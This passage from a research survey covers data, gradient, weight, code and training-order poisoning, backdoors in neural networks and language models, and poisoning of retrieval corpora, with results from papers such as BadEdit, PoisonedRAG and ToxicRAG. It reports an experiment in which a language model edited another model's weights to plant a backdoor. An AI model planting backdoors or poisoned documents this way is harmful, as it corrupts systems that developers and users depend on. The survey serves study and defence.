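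They also tested the idea on MNIST's handwritten digits. The attacker wanted the global model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. Ten honest users had 6,000 images each, and 2,000 poisoned images were enough to outweigh all 60,000. But the poisoned images contained pixel values that no real image can have. An attack restricted to valid pixel values also worked, though it needed many more images.

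Under the theorem, known limits on defending against gradient attacks also apply to data poisoning. According to *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, securing training against data poisoning is, in this setting, as hard as securing the aggregation of gradients. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) describes the two types of attack as "in fact equivalent", but this is true only under the theorem's conditions.

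Deep neural networks generally do not meet those conditions. Two neurons in a network can swap places, along with their connections, without changing any output. Many different sets of weights therefore give the same answers, and the learner cannot work out from any amount of data which set a user prefers. The theorem essentially applies if every layer except the last is fixed in advance.

### Turning malicious gradients into images

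An ordinary data poisoner can only cause gradients that some data would produce, and must usually choose that data before training starts. A gradient attacker has neither constraint. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, removed the second constraint to measure the effect of the first on deep networks.

They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and let the attacker add poisoned images to every batch. The attacker could see the current weights and knew the training method, but could not see the clean images in the batch. It used a separate set of similar images to estimate their gradient. At each step, the attacker did the following:

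1. Compute a malicious gradient with a known gradient attack.
2. Start from some images and adjust their pixels until their gradient resembles the malicious one as closely as possible.
3. Clip the pixels to valid values and add the images to the batch.

This technique, called gradient inversion, comes from privacy research, where an attacker uses a participant's gradient to reconstruct the private images that produced it. A solution must exist in that case because the gradient came from real images, but a malicious gradient may have no matching image.

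Little is Enough was the most successful of the three gradient attacks that Bouaziz and colleagues tried. It shifts each value of the average honest gradient by a multiple of the usual variation among honest gradients, so the result is harmful but does not stand out. This makes the attack useful against robust aggregation, which replaces the plain average with a rule meant to limit the influence of false updates. The researchers tested one such rule, Multi-Krum, which scores each gradient by its squared distances to its nearest neighbours and averages only the gradients with the lowest scores.

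The table compares the Little is Enough attack on gradients with the same attack carried out through images. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy. The percentages after "at" are the attacker's share of the batch.

| Training method | False gradients | Poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent, averaging | 10.2% accuracy at 1% | Three of four runs collapsed at 1% |
| Plain gradient descent, Multi-Krum set to tolerate 10% | 41.7% accuracy at 1%, 15.0% at 5% | Large loss of accuracy at 5% |
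| Adam, averaging | 10.2% accuracy at 1% | 66.3% accuracy at 1%, 62.1% at 20% |

Adam is a widely used training method that rescales the gradient before each step, which prevents abrupt divergence. It reached 67.1% accuracy without an attack, and the poisoned images did little harm to that accuracy. However, with 20% poison the model took 22 passes through the data to reach its best result, instead of 4. Multi-Krum accepted more than 90% of the images made with Little is Enough when they were at most 10% of the batch. It rejected almost all images made with a cruder attack that reverses the honest gradient when they made up at most 5%.

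Bouaziz and colleagues describe this as the first data poisoning attack to make a neural network useless with a small minority of poisoned points. It also shows how much less control an attacker has over the gradient when working through data. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. If the label is fixed, changing the image can therefore vary its gradient in at most 3,072 independent ways, whereas a gradient attacker can choose a separate number for every weight. The network that Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained on the same dataset had 2.7 million weights. An attacker would need nearly 900 images to have that many adjustable numbers, and even then could not produce every gradient, because pixel values are bounded and the network restricts how they affect the gradient.

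The attack works because the images only have to produce a gradient that is harmful enough, not an exact copy of the malicious one. It was most effective when pixels could take any value, less effective when pixel values had to be valid, and least effective when each image also had to stay very close to a real one.

The result is little evidence of what someone could do by putting poisoned pictures on the web and waiting for a company to collect them, because that person cannot see the weights during training or make new pictures at every step. According to Bouaziz and colleagues, earlier attacks on neural networks that fixed the poison in advance lowered accuracy only slightly. Their attacker can corrupt only data but otherwise has much of the access of a gradient attacker.

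### Changing only the labels

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, restricted the attacker further. The attacker can still see the model in every round but can't add or alter images. It controls a share k of the examples and may change the labels of a share b of those, so it can change at most a share k·b of all labels.

For each example it controls, the attacker calculates how far a new label would turn the overall gradient away from the honest direction, then makes the most damaging label changes. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi proved that this choice is optimal in any single round when the server averages gradients and the model is softmax regression, a simple classifier with one layer of weights. The proof does not cover a whole training run, where a less harmful change in one round might allow more damage later.

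In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the chosen flips generally reduced accuracy more than the same number of random flips. For a given number of flips, the attacker often did better by controlling many examples and changing few of them than by controlling few and changing most, because controlling more examples gives it more candidates to choose from.

The attack also worked on a small neural network and against two robust aggregation rules. One takes the median update for each weight, and the other, the trimmed mean, discards the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. Against both, the damage approached that of Little is Enough. The comparison somewhat favors label flipping because it matches the share of labels changed with the share of participants who send false gradients, and an attacker who changes 5% of the labels may have had far more than 5% to choose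 from. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also used a fixed version of Little is Enough, whereas Bouaziz and colleagues tuned the size of the shift to do the most damage.

An attacker who can only change labels can do less than one who can change gradients, so a defence built against gradient attackers can be worse than no defence. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, proved that plain averaging gives a smaller error than leading robust aggregation rules under label poisoning if the participants' data differ enough.

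Suppose four honest participants report updates of 0, 0, 0 and 10, which average 2.5. A fifth participant has poisoned labels and reports 0, but the limits on its data mean it could only have reported a value between 0 and 10. The mean of all five updates is 2, which is 0.5 away from the honest average. The median is 0, which is 2.5 away, because the honest participant with unusual data has no effect on it. If the attacker could report −1,000, the mean would fall to −198 and the median would still be 0. The safer rule therefore depends on whether the attacker can falsify the update itself.

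### What robust aggregation leaves

If a server does use a robust rule, the comparison between the two attacks depends on which error one measures. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, asked whether it is overkill to defend against arbitrary updates when the real threat is bad data. They looked at how far the trained model's loss on the honest participants' data ends up above its minimum. For a broad class of smooth losses, with f attackers among n participants, no method of the usual gradient-based kind can guarantee an error below the order of

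(f/n)·(ζ²/μ)

even if the attackers can only poison their data. Here ζ measures how much the honest participants' gradients differ, and μ describes how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. A method based on the trimmed mean achieves an error of the same order against arbitrary updates. So by this measure, protecting against the stronger attacker costs nothing extra, apart from constant factors.

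Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) found in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* that poisoned data and false updates affect generalisation error differently. Generalisation error is the gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new data. They studied stability, which is how much the trained model's loss can change when one honest training example changes. When f of the n participants are attackers and a robust rule averages the n − f most consistent gradients, poisoned data adds instability of the order of f/(n − f). False updates add at least the order of √(f/(n − 2f)) if a third or more of the participants are attackers.

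With 15 participants, these expressions are 0.5 and 1 if 5 are attackers, and about 0.9 and 2.6 if 7 are. The theorem describes how the errors grow, not their exact sizes, and Boudou and colleagues proved the gap using a specially constructed loss. In simulations with 15 participants, false updates also did more harm when fewer than a third were attackers, but it is still unknown whether the difference in that range is more than a constant factor.

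Timing explains part of the gap. In the proof, the gradient attackers watch the messages between the server and the honest participants. When one honest example changes, they notice and switch to a completely different update, which turns a tiny change into a large one. Data poisoners cannot react because they have already fixed their dataset. Their updates must also be gradients of the loss, which limits the damage they can do.

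This does not contradict the 2022 equivalence theorem, although both results concern convex losses. The theorem concerns only where the global model ends up, allows the attacker as much poisoned data as necessary, and excludes attackers whose gradients never converge. Boudou and colleagues point out that it also applies only when the server combines updates without a robust rule.

### The dispute over practical severity

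In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that research had exaggerated the danger of both attacks. Many papers assumed that an attacker controls up to 25% of participants. A quarter of the roughly one billion installations of Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar's team tested much smaller shares on systems with no defence except averaging, with attackers who wanted to lower overall accuracy.

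| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of participants | Model poisoning by 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Model poisoning did more damage than data poisoning with a tenth as many attackers, and the damage was sizeable on two of the datasets. Simple defences nearly eliminated the damage. With robust aggregation rules, attackers who controlled 1% of participants reduced accuracy by less than 1% in most settings. One defence that takes little computation shrinks any update above a fixed size, which counters model replacement because that attack relies on multiplying the attacker's update. Limiting how much data each participant contributes worked well against data poisoning.

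Shejwalkar and colleagues consider only two kinds of attacker realistic, and the table compares these two. One prepares poisoned data in advance without knowing the model, and the other sees the model and manipulates updates during training. Some of the difference in damage may therefore come from what the attacker knows and when it acts, as well as from whether it corrupts data or gradients.

Farhadkhani and colleagues replied that gradient attacks are realistic, since an attacker can get the same effect by submitting data. They argue that on a web platform this takes only fake accounts, and Facebook reported removing around 6 billion of those in 2019. This is a good objection to assuming that every attack requires 250 million compromised phones. But their theorem covers convex, personalised learning, and it does not show that fake accounts could do equal damage to a deep network with a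 robust aggregation rule.

The reassuring results also do not cover backdoors, which Shejwalkar and colleagues left out. The eight attackers in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction experiment were 0.01% of participants, a share that Shejwalkar and colleagues accept as practical. Capping the size of updates would probably have weakened that attack, but testing overall accuracy would not have revealed it.

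Recent papers differ on which attack deserves attention. *XFED* (2026) sets data poisoning aside because it has been "only minimally effective" at reducing a shared model's accuracy. *PoiCGAN* (2026) prefers data poisoning because it considers model poisoning far less practical. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) likewise calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic. These judgements are compatible because *XFED*'s concerns the harm an attack does, while the other two concern how easily someone can carry it out.

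### Access and power

Data poisoning requires less access than corrupting gradient updates. Anyone whose data a developer collects can attempt it, even if the developer does all the training on its own computers. A gradient attack is possible only where the system accepts updates computed by others.

Corrupting data and corrupting gradients differ only in the access they require when the attacker can submit any data, the learner fits that data closely, and only the model's final weights matter. The equivalence theorem describes such a case. A gradient attacker also has more power when rules about valid pixels or labels restrict the data, when it can react during training and a data poisoner cannot, or when the model has far more weights than the data has adjustable values. Most federated training of deep networks has all of these features, so a gradient attacker usually has more power there.

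A server can also remove the extra power that a participant gains by corrupting updates directly. Boudou and colleagues suggest requiring zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets a participant prove its update follows from a dataset it committed to earlier, without revealing the data. The participant can then no longer multiply its update by 100 or change its behaviour halfway through training, but it can still relabel its images of stop signs before committing to the dataset.

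## Backdoors made by changing weights, code or training order

A participant in federated learning who sends a false update can plant a backdoor without falsifying any training data. When a single developer trains the model, attackers can do the same by editing the weights, flipping bits in the memory that holds them, tampering with the training code, or controlling the order in which the model sees genuine examples.

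Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that the aim of planting a backdoor is "orthogonal" to the method of poisoning. For example, the trained nearest-mean classifier with a trigger consists of four numbers, the coordinates of the two class means. Two poisoned training points moved the mean of class A from (0, 0) to (1.67, 5), which made the classifier assign (10, 30) to A. Someone with write access to a stored model trained on clean data could change class A's mean to (1.67, 5) directly and produce an identical backdoored model.

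### Editing the weights

Hong and colleagues edited the weights of image classifiers after training, so the training data and the training run can be clean. In their scenario, a customer pays the attacker to train a model, and the attacker alters it before handing it over. Many neurons in a trained network contribute little to its answers. The attacker changes the weights so that some of these neurons respond to the trigger and push the output towards the attacker's label. On four image datasets, the backdoors worked at least 96% of the time and lowered accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points.

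Large language models have far more weights, but researchers already had methods for correcting a single fact in one by rewriting a small part of the model. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapted these methods to make a rare word trigger the attacker's answer. In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the backdoor worked on every triggered film review, and the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test fell only from 44.5% to 44.3%. Fine-tuning the same model on a poisoned set of film reviews produced a backdoor that worked 99.29% of the time, but reduced the question-answering score to 31.6%.

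*BadEdit* is a borderline case because the attacker makes 15 poisoned examples, each with the trigger and a false label, but uses them to calculate a change to a few layers rather than for ordinary training. The victim never receives the examples, so they have no poisoned dataset to find.

In 2026, researchers began using language models to edit model weights. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) described a trigger and a target label to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and gave it another model's weights to modify. Astra had no examples of the task and could not run the other model or compute its gradients. The researchers compared Astra's edits with poisoned fine-tuning that used the same trigger.

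| Model | Route | Weights changed | Accuracy on clean inputs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model, sorting news stories | Poisoned fine-tuning | 99.84% | 94.02% | 100% |
| | Direct editing | 0.02% | 94.50% | 100% |
| Small network, reading digits | Poisoned fine-tuning | 91.33% | 95.19% | 99.82% |
| | Direct editing | 6 weights | 94.99% | 100% |
| ResNet-18, classifying photographs | Poisoned fine-tuning | Over 99.99% | 90.67% | 94.58% |
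| | Direct editing | 0.75% | 90.53% | 100% |

The two routes produce almost the same behaviour from very different weights. The experiment measured the models that the editors returned, not how often a request succeeds, so it doesn't show how reliable editing is. Of the five language models tested as editors, only Astra succeeded on all three targets. On the news model, the other four had success rates of 0.88% to 3.45%.

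Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, checked that such a backdoor is in the weights. After a language model had finished editing the weights, they shut it down, loaded only the altered weights into a fresh program and kept everything else the same. Over 18 editing sessions, the backdoors worked 99.2% of the time on average.

The trigger can sometimes be read from the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that does this without running the model or seeing any data. The method's top candidate was part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. It failed on all 16 models in a test where the attacker had adapted to it.

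### Flipping bits after deployment

An attacker can also alter weights without permission to write to them. Computer memory stores each weight as bits, in rows of cells that hold electric charge. If a program accesses one row rapidly and repeatedly, it can disturb neighbouring rows enough to flip some of their bits, an effect called Rowhammer. A program running on the same machine as a model can use this to corrupt the copy of the weights in memory, while the training data, training code and stored weight file remain clean.

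Early designs needed many bit flips. Two of them required 84 and 12 to plant a backdoor in a small image classifier, according to *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number to one for models that store their weights at full precision. But an attacker can't flip just any bit, because only a small share of memory cells are vulnerable and their locations differ from chip to chip. Rowhammer also usually flips other bits. *ROBBIN* therefore designs each backdoor around the flips a particular chip would produce. On three memory chips, its backdoors worked close to 90% of the time, and accuracy on clean images stayed above 83%.

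In *BridgeHammer*, Wang, Roy and Fei (2026) attacked computers whose main processor and graphics processor share memory. They flipped bits in memory after the weights had loaded and before the model answered its first query. The backdoor worked 88.9% of the time on average and persisted through all later queries.

Researchers usually call bit-flip attacks "inference-time" because they happen after deployment. Roy and colleagues list both "inference-time attacks" and "model poisoning" among their keywords. If attacks are instead classified by whether they change the model's parameters θ, bit flips belong with training-time attacks.

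Still, "training-time" is a poor name for an attack on a model that is no longer being trained. It also suggests that someone must retrain the model to undo the attack, but the operator can reload the weights from a clean file. Other servers running the same model are unaffected because the attack changes only one copy of the weights. "Parameter-changing attack" would describe the whole group more accurately.

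An attack can use hardware faults during training or at inference. Cai, Zhang and Yao (2022) used Rowhammer during training to corrupt the network's intermediate signals so that it would learn a backdoor. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026), the model already has a backdoor, and a hardware fault activates it. The fault can corrupt the image or an intermediate signal. If it corrupts only a signal, the input x is unchanged, so no predicate Bd(x) can describe the trigger. To cover this case, the definition of a backdoor would have to let the predicate depend on the hardware's state as well as the input.

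### Changing the training code

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe an attacker who adds malicious code to a software library that others use for training. This attacker never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model. During training, the code copies the examples in each batch, adds the trigger to the copies and gives them the attacker's label. It then adds the loss on these copies to the ordinary loss. The copies exist only briefly in memory, so the stored dataset stays clean.

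A classifier trained on ImageNet from scratch with this code gave the attacker's label to 99% of images with a nine-pixel pattern. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 65.3%, the same as without the attack.

Poisoned examples do exist during this attack, so it is reasonable to ask whether it is data poisoning. Let P(D) stand for the altered copies that the code makes from the clean data D, and A′ for the training algorithm with the malicious code. Then, roughly,

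A′(D) = A(D ∪ P(D))

The left side describes a corrupted algorithm trained on clean data, and the right side describes an uncorrupted algorithm trained on poisoned data. The equation is only approximate, partly because the code keeps adjusting the balance between the two losses. Since both sides give the same weights, it is impossible to tell from the finished model which description is correct.

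What the attacker controls is a better guide. Here the attacker controls A and has no access to D, so neither checking nor replacing the dataset would stop the attack. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov distinguish attackers in this way, by whether they change data, models or code. Hong and colleagues use "poisoning" more broadly, to cover both data poisoning and code poisoning, and contrast both with their own method of changing the weights directly. Under NIST's definitions, those direct changes are also poisoning, specifically model poisoning.

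If the malicious code saved its altered copies to the dataset, the attack would instead be data poisoning, even though the attacker used code to carry it out. Another developer could then train on the saved files with clean code and still get a backdoored model.

### Changing the order of genuine examples

Training programs normally shuffle the data and process it in small batches. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who controls the shuffling and batching, for instance through the software that fetches files from a disk. Every example that reaches the model is genuine and has its original label.

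A model with one weight shows why training order matters. Suppose it trains on ten examples with x = 1, y = 0 and ten with x = 1, y = 1. The weight w starts at 0, and the step size is 0.25, so each step moves w halfway to the current label. w ends at 0.999 if all the 0s come first and at 0.001 if all the 1s come first. The value that best fits the twenty examples is 0.5.

Shumailov and colleagues give a general formula. For N small steps of size η from the starting weights θ₁, the result is approximately

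θ₁ − η Σⱼ gⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ Hⱼgₖ, where k runs over the batches before j

Here gⱼ is the gradient of batch j at the starting weights, and Hⱼ describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. Reordering the batches doesn't affect the first sum, but an attacker can use it to change the second, which includes only pairs in which batch k comes before batch j. Because the second sum is multiplied by η², order matters less when the steps are small.

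In their experiments, reordering whole batches lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%, but had almost no effect on a news story classifier. Reordering individual examples, which changes the make-up of each batch, kept the accuracy of image classifiers close to random guessing for most of training.

The same paper describes a backdoor attack. The attacker privately adds a trigger to some images and calculates the gradient they would produce, then looks for genuine images with a similar gradient and feeds those to the model. The model therefore never sees the trigger during training. This attacker may only select from existing images, whereas Bouaziz and colleagues later altered images to imitate a malicious gradient.

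When the attacker had access to the model and used a trigger that affected 30% of the image, the attack gave an average of 91% of triggered images the chosen label, compared with over 99% for ordinary poisoned data. Results varied widely with the target label. Without access to the model, the best average was 68%. A trigger made of white lines reached at most 34%, even with access. The attack therefore shows that a backdoor is possible without any false example, but it gives the attacker less freedom to choose the trigger.

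The attacks that Shumailov and colleagues use to lower accuracy change only the order of the data. They describe their backdoor attack the same way, but it uses "batch replacement", in which some examples may appear repeatedly and others not at all. This changes how much influence each example has as well as when the model trains on it.

Pure reordering isn't data poisoning in the usual sense, because the attacker doesn't add or change any examples. The order of the examples is part of the training algorithm A, as are the random numbers that an attacker corrupts in Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoor. Batch replacement is harder to classify. Most researchers would probably call it data poisoning if someone planted a backdoor by duplicating some genuine images in a stored dataset and deleting others. Batch replacement does much the same to the stream of examples that reaches the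 model, except that the attacker can adjust the selection as the weights change.

Code poisoning and batch replacement count as data poisoning if "training data" means everything on which the program calculates a loss, but not if it means only the stored files. The narrower meaning is more useful because it separates attackers who need access to the dataset from those who need access to the software.

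### The trainer's and the downstream user's viewpoints

In 2020, Kurita, Michel and Neubig described an attack in which a publisher fine-tunes a language model on poisoned data and releases the weights for others to download. They called it "weight poisoning". Later papers classify it differently. Wang, Lu and Li discuss it under training-data poisoning, and Liu, Xu and colleagues list it under training-time poisoning. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) puts it under weight manipulation and contrasts it with poisoning a training set. *BadEdit* also separates weight poisoning from data poisoning, although it describes the weight poisoner as fine-tuning on a poisoned dataset.

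These classifications reflect different viewpoints. The trainer can see the data, the code and the training run. Because the dataset is poisoned and the algorithm is ordinary, the method is data poisoning from the trainer's viewpoint. A downstream user, who uses a model that another party trained, sees only the finished weights. The user's own data may be entirely clean, and the corruption arrives inside the model, so to the user this is model poisoning. The EU AI Act associates model poisoning with "pre-trained components", which matches the user's viewpoint.

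Lin and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack that does not alter the model's internals. This is true of the attacker's own actions, which change only the dataset, but training on the poisoned data still changes the weights of the model the user receives.

The table applies both viewpoints to the cases above. It assumes that the user downloads the weights and doesn't train a model from scratch.

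| Case | Stored training data | What the trainer faces | What the downstream user faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger poisons web pages that an honest publisher trains on | Poisoned | Data poisoning | A poisoned model |
| A dishonest publisher fine-tunes on its own poisoned data | Poisoned | No attack, since the trainer is the attacker | A poisoned model |
| Someone edits the weights before release | Clean | Model poisoning, if the trainer is not the attacker | A poisoned model |
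| Malicious library code makes poisoned copies | Clean | Code poisoning | A poisoned model |
| An attacker controls which examples arrive and when | Clean | An attack on the training algorithm | A poisoned model |
| Bits flip on the user's own server | Clean | Nothing | A poisoned copy of a clean model |

When the publisher is dishonest, naming the attack from the user's viewpoint is more natural because the user is the only victim. This also matches Fendley and colleagues' use of "model poisoning" for an attacker who hands the victim a finished model. If a stranger poisoned the publisher's data, the publisher and the user are both victims, and each can correctly use a different name for the same attack.

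A trainer can inspect the dataset, the code and the source of the random numbers, but a downstream user usually can't. Even if the dataset is published and proves to be clean, someone could still have edited the weights or used malicious training code.

A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model is both a user and a trainer. The downloaded model may contain a backdoor, and fine-tuning on clean data does not always remove it. *BadEdit* fine-tuned its backdoored models on a full set of clean film reviews, and the trigger still worked 100% of the time in GPT-2 XL and 89% of the time in the larger GPT-J.

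## Poisoned retrieval corpora and agent memory

An attacker who cannot reach a language model's training data, code or weights may still control some of the text it receives. Many deployed systems search a collection of documents for every question and pass the results to the model. False documents in that collection can change the system's answers without changing the model's weights. Researchers usually call this poisoning, but they disagree about whether it is data poisoning, and NIST classifies it as another kind of attack.

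### How retrieval-augmented generation works

A language model's weights hold no information about events after its training, and the model may invent answers on topics its training data barely covered. According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), Facebook's AI research group introduced a partial remedy, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in 2020. A program called a retriever looks for relevant texts in a store known as the corpus or knowledge base, and a language model bases its answer on them.

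The retriever is usually a trained neural network that converts each text in the corpus into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. It embeds each question too, then scores every text by how similar its embedding is to the question's, for instance by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The k texts with the highest scores go into the model's input along with the question.

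Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, and the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" has the embedding (3, 4). A page about OpenAI's history at (2, 4) scores 3·2 + 4·4 = 22, and a page about Apple's managers at (4, 1) scores 16. If k is 1, the model reads only the page about OpenAI.

In the notation f(θ, C, x), the context C is now the result of a search. With B for the corpus, φ for the retriever's weights and R for the search, the system's output is

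f(θ, R(x, B; φ), x)

An attacker who adds documents changes B and leaves θ, φ and the question x alone.

### Being retrieved and steering the answer

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng et al., 2024) studies an attacker who picks a question and a false answer, such as "Tim Cook" for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" The attacker cannot read the corpus or query the language model, but can add a few texts to the corpus, perhaps by editing Wikipedia or publishing web pages that the system will collect.

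Formally, the attacker looks for a set of texts Γ that maximises the share of target questions Q for which f(θ, R(Q, B ∪ Γ; φ), Q) is the chosen answer. This resembles the two-level problem of data poisoning, with a search where the training used to be. Zou and colleagues did not solve it directly. They derived two conditions that each planted text should meet:

- Retrieval condition: the text is among the k texts that the retriever selects for the question.
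- Generation condition: the model gives the attacker's answer when this text alone is its context.

The conditions can conflict. A copy of the question scores very high but contains no answer, while a persuasive false story may score too low to reach the model. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts. GPT-4 wrote the second part, a false claim of about 30 words, such as that Tim Cook had left Apple to run OpenAI. The researchers checked that a model given the claim gave the wrong answer, and asked GPT-4 for a new version if it did not. Each claim took about two requests on average.

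The first part gets the text retrieved. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever uses the question itself as the first part. In the two-number example, a text that opens with the question might have the embedding (3, 3.9) and score 24.6, which is higher than the genuine page's score. An attacker who has the retriever's weights can instead adjust the words of the first part to raise the score. Zou and colleagues did this with HotFlip, a standard method for making adversarial examples. This step is very close to an evasion attack on the retriever, because it changes the text the retriever processes and leaves the retriever's weights fixed.

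They tested the attack on three sets of questions, each with its own corpus: Natural Questions (2,681,468 texts), HotpotQA (5,233,329) and MS-MARCO (8,841,823). They attacked 100 questions from each set, planted five texts per question and gave the model five retrieved texts to read. The table gives results for Google's PaLM 2 model. Its second column shows the share of those retrieved texts that the attacker had planted.

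| What each planted text contains | Planted share, Natural Questions | Success, Natural Questions | Success, HotpotQA | Success, MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 100% | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| The false claim only | 48% | 69% | 100% | 57% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% | 93% | 71% |
| The question and the false claim | 96% | 97% | 99% | 91% |

The first two rows show why an attacker needs both conditions. Copies of the question filled the context but changed almost no answers, and false claims alone did well only where the retriever happened to select them. The full attack, run without knowledge of the retriever, succeeded 88% to 99% of the time across eight language models. It also succeeded at least 94% of the time on a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages. It was weaker against an agent that searched repeatedly and reasoned between searches, succeeding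 52% to 72% of the time.

These figures depend partly on the experiment's design. Zou and colleagues planted five texts and gave the model five retrieved texts, so it often received no genuine ones. The attack succeeded less often when they gave the model more texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the attack works only when planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer.

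In *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) later gave the model 50 texts per question, at most five of which were written to mislead it on that question. The attack still succeeded on 67% of questions from Natural Questions, 87% from HotpotQA and 64% from MS-MARCO. This shows that an attacker does not need to fill the context, but it does not refute the objection, since most of the other texts may not have contained the answer either.

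### One document per question

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) limits the attacker to one document per question. The attacker writes the document to present the false answer as news. It describes what people used to believe, an invented event that overturned the belief, and institutions that supposedly accept the change. For a question about who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, the document says that older cast lists credit Greg Wise, that newly catalogued studio contracts corrected an error, and that several film archives now name Hugh Grant.

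Against four models with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights, this attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of the questions from Natural Questions, 74% to 80% of those from HotpotQA and 61% to 63% of those from MS-MARCO. Zou and colleagues' method, limited to one document, succeeded on 22% to 46% across the three datasets.

The corpora were tiny, however. Lu and colleagues used only 115 to 127 genuine passages for Natural Questions and 200 for HotpotQA, so their 100 planted documents made up nearly half of the Natural Questions corpus and a third of the HotpotQA corpus. The attack was weakest on MS-MARCO, where they used 9,139 genuine passages. In a separate test on HotpotQA, they used up to 100,000 genuine documents, far fewer than the millions in Zou and colleagues' experiments.

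In their tests on Natural Questions, their method got a planted document ranked first for only 47% of questions, compared with 90% for Zou and colleagues' method, but it changed far more answers. The comparison is rough because it also counts documents planted for other questions. Still, it suggests that once a document is in the context, its wording can matter more than its rank.

### The dispute over the word "poisoning"

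Mu and colleagues call these attacks data poisoning, although they note that the attacker does not need to touch the model's weights. Zou and colleagues prefer "knowledge corruption" and stress that they do not poison a training dataset. Lu and colleagues use "knowledge poisoning" and contrast it with conventional data poisoning, which works through learned parameters.

Planting a document in a retrieval corpus resembles data poisoning in three ways: the attacker acts before anyone asks the question, the document stays in place, and it changes the answers other people get. These similarities can be used to argue for the word "poisoning", but they don't distinguish poisoning from evasion. A sticker that makes other people's cars misread a stop sign has all three features too, and it is an evasion attack.

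The sticker alters the object the car has to recognise, whereas in corpus poisoning the user's question reaches the RAG system intact and the attacker alters something the system consults. Corpus poisoning is not evasion if "input" means only the user's question. But if "input" means everything that enters the language model, the attack looks like evasion of that model, because the attacker has altered part of what it receives.

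Replacing a language model removes any backdoor in the old weights, but a false document stays in the corpus and can still reach the new model. Zou and colleagues' texts worked on eight language models and, with success rates of 83% to 100%, on three retrievers. A false document can also lose its effect without anyone noticing it, because new genuine texts may outrank it. New texts can counteract poison that a model has already learned from only if training continues.

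The case against calling a malicious document in a retrieval corpus "poisoning" is that it changes no model weights and its effect ends when the document is deleted, whereas deleting a poisoned training example does nothing to a model that has already learned from it.

### A test with nearest neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no learned weights, is a useful test of both objections. "Training" it means storing labelled examples, and it classifies an input by a vote among the k stored examples closest to that input.

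Suppose the stored examples are 0, 1 and 2 with the label A and 8, 9 and 10 with the label B, and k is 3. The nearest neighbours of the input 7 are 8, 9 and 10, so the classifier outputs B. An attacker then adds two examples at 7 with the label A. The nearest neighbours of 7 are now the two false examples and 8, so the classifier outputs A by two votes to one. It still outputs B for the input 9. If the operator deletes the two false examples, the classifier immediately outputs B for 7 again, without retraining.

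Researchers would ordinarily call this data poisoning, and it fits NIST's definition because the attacker controls part of the training data. Yet no weights changed, and deletion ended the effect, so neither fact is enough to rule out data poisoning.

A false example has to be close to the input, which corresponds to the retrieval condition in RAG, and carry the wrong label, which corresponds to the generation condition. Because the classifier counts votes, the attacker needs two of the three neighbours. A language model instead uses the text of the retrieved documents, so a single document that explains why the others are out of date may be enough.

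The comparison removes two objections, but it does not prove that corpus poisoning is data poisoning. A nearest-neighbour classifier learns only from its stored examples, whereas a RAG system has both training data D and a corpus B, and inspecting every item in D would not reveal a poisoned document in B. The language model also has its own knowledge, which may contradict a false document. Corpus poisoning counts as data poisoning if the term covers whatever the whole system retains between queries, but not if it covers only the data the model was trained on.

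The narrower definition is more useful because it helps an investigator work out which data to look at. "Retrieval corpus poisoning" then refers to an inference-time attack, since it leaves the parameters θ unchanged. It can still do lasting harm to many users, so a change in θ, which was a fairly good sign of lasting harm in the earlier cases, is not necessary for it here.

### Formal definitions and triggers

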